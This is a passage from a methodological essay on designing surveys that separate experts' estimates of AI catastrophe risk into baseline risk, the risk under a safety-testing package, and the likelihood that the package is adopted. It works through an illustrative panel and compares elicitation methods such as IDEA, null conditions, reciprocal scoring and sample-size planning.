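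Small mismatches may not be mistakes. Someone who expects governments to adopt the package mainly in the most dangerous futures can reasonably state a lower figure than the calculation gives, as in the earlier treaty example. A package adopted in 2030 also has less time to work than one that starts in 2027.

The next table is a rough plot of expected outcome (left to right) against preventable risk (bottom to top), using Nils's corrected answer.

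| Preventable risk | Expected outcome below 5% | Expected outcome 5–20% | Expected outcome above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 20 points | | Kenji (10%, 36 points) | Iris (34%, 30 points) |
| 2–20 points | Lucia (3%, 4 points) | Nils (12%, 15 points) | Jamal (40%, 4 points) |
| Below 2 points | Marta (2%, 0.2 points) | | |

A survey that asked only for p(doom) would miss how much risk each person thinks the package would remove. Jamal's p(doom) is 13 times Lucia's, yet both think the package would remove four percentage points of risk. Kenji thinks it would remove the most, but he expects people to adopt it anyway, so making adoption certain would lower his p(doom) by only six points, compared with 24 for Iris.

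As with the biorisk study, the analyst should calculate each person's preventable risk before taking a median. The median of the six people's reductions is 9.5 percentage points, whereas subtracting the panel's median risk under the package (4.5%) from its median default risk (30%) gives 25.5 points.

To separate disagreement about danger from disagreement about the response, the analyst can divide each person's calculated expected outcome by their default risk. The result, 85% for Iris and 68% for Lucia, is the share of the danger that would remain after the response that person expects. Iris and Lucia disagree almost entirely about how dangerous AI is. Iris's expected outcome is ten times Lucia's because her default risk is eight times as high and her remaining share is 1.25 times as high.

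Iris and Kenji have the same default risk, so their 24-point disagreement comes entirely from their views of the response. If Iris accepted Kenji's view of what people will do but kept her own view of how well each response works, her expected outcome would fall from 34% to 17%. About 17 points of the gap therefore come from what they expect people to do, and seven from how well they think it would work. (Starting from Kenji's answers instead gives 19 and five, so the split is approximate.) Iris should discuss politics with Kenji and AI capabilities with Lucia.

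The marginal question, which asks what extra money would achieve, can change the comparison again. Suppose Kenji thinks an extra $100 million would prevent catastrophe in 20 futures out of a million, because governments are likely to act without it. Lucia knows of a cheap fix that nobody is paying for, so she estimates 200 in a million. Kenji's estimate of preventable risk is nine times hers, but her answer to the marginal question gives a funder ten times as much reason to spend the money.

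### Six ways to ask

| Design | Cost | Main bias or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Split the sample between wordings | Very little time per person, but hundreds of people per wording | Shows only group averages |
| Ask each person everything | Perhaps 15 minutes each | People guess that the package ought to help |
| Vary the order of questions | Almost nothing | Reveals the influence of earlier answers but doesn't remove it |
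| Delphi rounds | Several weeks, and some people drop out | People may move towards the group for the wrong reasons |
| IDEA protocol | About a month and a skilled facilitator | Discussion can spread a shared mistake |
| Choose between funding packages | A few minutes, plus careful design | People may favour their own field or employer |

Splitting the sample is the easiest design to add to a large survey. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace sent most of the questions to a random 5–50% of respondents, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. When large groups are assigned at random, they differ only by chance, apart from the wording they see. But comparing their averages doesn't show how much of a reduction each person expects. If the average is 20% under the baseline and 10% under the package, everyone may expect a ten-point reduction, or half may expect twenty points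 and half none.

Asking each person every question shows which of these is true and allows the check that caught Nils. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a medical model that needed several thousand conditional probabilities from experts. The researchers grouped related probabilities so that the experts didn't have to keep switching between suppositions. This is a reason to put the baseline and package questions on the same page, although it makes it more obvious that one number should be lower. Half the respondents should see the package first. If the average preventable risk is 12 points in one order and 6 in the other, the analyst should report both figures.

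The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a kind of Delphi study. Experts answer alone, see everyone's anonymous answers, discuss them and answer again in private. The organiser then averages the final answers without asking anyone to agree. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, written for people who run rare disease trials, recommends anonymous charts so that senior people have less influence.

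The best evidence for IDEA comes from forecasts that researchers could check. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked people about events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many crown-of-thorns starfish a survey would count. Seventy-six people answered the first round and 58 the second, by email over about five weeks. Group averages almost always beat individuals, and discussion improved the estimates further. During the discussion, one participant corrected a prediction of 60 starfish per count to 0.6, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

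Discussion seems to be better at fixing misunderstandings than at settling deep disagreements. Two of the reef questions turned out to be ambiguous, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds. *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates* covers how African wildlife copes with different land uses. After the experts talked, the uncertainty around the average score fell for 85% of the animal scores and 88% of the plant scores. Their scores may have become more accurate or only more alike. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, by contrast, four months of argument barely changed either side's views on the risk of extinction from AI.

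Experts using IDEA also give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. Suppose an expert answers 4%, 22% and 10%, with 60% confidence. Hemming and colleagues would multiply the distance from the best guess to each end of the range by 80/60, giving an 80% range of 2% to 26%. This makes ranges comparable between experts with different levels of confidence. Experts can then change the new range if it doesn't match what they believe.

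The effort required grows quickly with the number of questions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) used IDEA in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* to estimate how much AI helps cybercriminals. A single risk model could take experts up to a month of part-time work. Six questions would take far less time, but the organisers would still need to find people who know about both AI and policy.

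Respondents can choose between funding packages instead of estimating tiny probabilities. Suppose they can either give $100 million to AI safety research or buy a lottery ticket with a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. The organiser adjusts the ticket's odds until the respondent has no preference. If that happens at 1 in 2,000, the respondent thinks the money would remove a two-thousandth of the remaining risk. For a respondent whose expected outcome is a 10% chance of catastrophe, that is 0.005 percentage points. Offering a choice between AI research and malaria nets would be a mistake here, because the answer would also depend on how much the respondent values preventing malaria relative to preventing an AI catastrophe.

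A large survey with split wordings and a small IDEA panel would complement each other, because the survey can measure how common a view is and the panel can find out why people hold it.

### Checking the answers

A respondent may lower their estimate simply because a question begins with "suppose". To test for this, the organiser can add a null condition, a supposition that should leave the forecast unchanged. For example, the lottery might move an AI standards committee's annual meeting from Geneva to Vienna. If this supposition lowers the average estimate by one point and the package lowers it by four, the package probably accounts for about three of those four points.

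In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) used a null condition to test an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, on a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. The model read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast later events. Lee and colleagues could also copy the saved game, change a civilisation's government to a republic and see what followed, so they could check forecasts about that intervention. The model's error, measured by the Brier score (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome), was 0.169 with no condition, 0.165 with a null condition and 0.360 with the change of government.

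This suggests the model reacted to the change itself and not to the word "if". But it was a small pilot with one model, and similar average errors don't prove that each forecast stayed the same, so a panel organiser should compare individual answers. The game might one day help train or select human forecasters, but in a pilot with ten people, their combined forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over all the options.

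#### Very small probabilities

The wording of a question matters most when the probabilities are tiny. In a public survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was less than one in ten million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of very unlikely events. The format probably affects experts less than the public, but it may still affect them.

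According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat a very small chance as zero, but often greatly overestimate it when made to think about it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies instead of percentages for chances below 1%. It also warns against comparing figures such as 1 in 500 and 1 in 700, because some readers take the larger number to mean the larger risk. The questionnaire therefore uses the same million futures for every answer about marginal effort.

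The organiser can also test whether people's answers respond to the amount of effort by asking one random group about $100 million and another about $1 billion. The larger sum should normally achieve more, though perhaps less than ten times as much. If both groups give an average of 50 futures in a million, the answers probably express a general feeling that money would help a bit.

#### Scoring without an outcome

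Nobody will observe both the baseline and the package, so nobody can score those forecasts directly. Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for its long-range questions, rewards forecasters for predicting another panel's answers. Karger and colleagues tested it on 1,284 people with questions whose answers would soon be known, such as oil prices later that month. People competing to match a panel of superforecasters were about as accurate as people competing to match the actual outcomes, though slightly less accurate on a measure that also covered their ranges. Both groups were more accurate than people who knew accuracy wouldn't affect their reward.

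Karger and colleagues then had two teams separately estimate how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83, but teams can agree because they share the same mistake. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. They also ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, although several later studies found weak evidence for such orders.

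The method has a particular problem with AI, because an employee of an AI company who knows of a dangerous test result that the other panel can't know about scores better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information, since someone on the other team will probably find the same article, but this won't work for company secrets. Sceptics competing to match a worried panel also have reason to hide their real views. It would be safer to ask people separately for their own estimates and for their predictions of the other panel's, and to reward only the predictions.

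Of the 19 people who answered a survey after the COVID-19 tournament, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, though the average difference was only about 15%.

#### Questions with answers in a few years

Some related forecasts do resolve soon. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters had given a 9.3% chance to the score that AI reached on the MATH mathematics test, while experts had given it 21.4%. The superforecasters also gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month. These results test only forecasts of what AI can do.

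Each judgment needs its own indicators. For response probability, forecasters could predict whether a major economy will require independent testing by the end of 2028. For the effect of the package, they could predict how often outside testers will find serious faults that developers missed. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* proposes that people on opposing sides agree in advance which short-term results would change their long-term estimates. Iris might say that her estimate of the risk under the package would rise from 10% to 20% if testers found almost nothing that developers had missed. Without that commitment, she could later dismiss the result as irrelevant.

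### False precision, fatigue and advocacy

An obvious objection to the questionnaire is that six guesses are no better than one. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report a similar worry from a workshop of 22 experts, who thought more detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy when data are poor. More detail also gives experts more connections to consider, since going from five quantities to ten raises the number of pairs from 10 to 45.

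This is a good reason to keep the questionnaire short and report ranges, but not to go back to p(doom). Someone who gives only an expected outcome must still guess what people will do and how well it will work, and nobody else can see those guesses. A person may also be surer of a comparison than of either number. Marta might have no idea whether the default risk is 0.5% or 5%, but feel confident that the package would barely change it. Jackson and colleagues make the related point that risk models can give different estimates of the damage but still rank the same measure as most helpful, and a funder often needs only the ranking.

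Fatigue is a smaller problem for six questions than for the dozens in a full risk model. Murray and colleagues let experts answer over a longer period and skipped some quantities that AI was unlikely to change much. For a general survey, it seems better to ask fewer people all six questions than to ask each person a random three, because the analyst needs all six answers from each person to check whether they fit together.

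The hardest objection to answer is that these questionnaires are a form of advocacy. Scientific American reported critics' view that the effective altruism movement's focus on speculative AI disasters distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A questionnaire that describes a safety package and then asks what respondents could do themselves may look like an attempt to recruit them. Organisers can reduce this problem by having a sceptic help write the package, publishing the analysis plan before collecting answers, and putting the question about personal influence last. They should also let respondents answer that effort would make things worse.

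Respondents may also slant their answers to promote a policy. Someone who wants the package could claim that it would cut the risk from 40% to 1%, and an opponent could claim that it would do nothing. A null condition won't expose either of them, because both can leave their risk estimate unchanged in that condition. Anonymity removes the chance to impress colleagues, and written reasons can be challenged by others, but a determined campaigner can still distort the results of a small panel.

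### A feasible first study

The cheapest place to start is the AI Impacts survey, which already gives different extinction questions to random groups. One of these asks about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years. The organisers could divide respondents among four versions of it:

- the existing wording
- the existing wording, plus an instruction to assume that companies and governments keep today's safety practices and add no others
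- the existing wording, plus an instruction to assume that a lottery has put the testing package into force
- the existing wording, plus a null condition

The baseline instruction should cover companies as well as governments. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience about the risk from unimpeded AI development, but people could still assume that companies would do more safety work voluntarily. It is hard to imagine practices staying unchanged for a century, but a shorter period would make the answers harder to compare with earlier surveys.

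The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread. If it is 25 percentage points, detecting a five-point difference between two averages takes 392 people per group, or 1,568 across the four groups. The 25-point figure is a guess that the organisers could check against the 2023 data. A survey with 2,778 respondents, as in 2023, would have about 694 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 3.8 points.

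At the 2023 response rate of about 15%, the organisers of a separate study would need to invite roughly 10,500 researchers. Paying each respondent $50, as Grace did, would cost about $78,000. Adding the versions to an already planned survey would cost very little.

The study would be much more useful if each group then answered the other group's version of the question. The organisers could calculate each person's preventable risk as the difference between their baseline and package answers, and check whether the order of the versions mattered. If those differences had a standard deviation of 15 points, 441 people would be enough to detect an average reduction of two points, and the two groups would total 784.

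All respondents should also say how likely they think people are to adopt the package. Suppose the average answer is 20% under the baseline, 12% under the package and 19% with the existing wording. If respondents typically give the package a 50% chance of adoption, their expected outcome should be about 16%, or lower if they also expect partial measures to help. The 19% average would then suggest that many people had answered the existing question as if nobody would respond to the danger.
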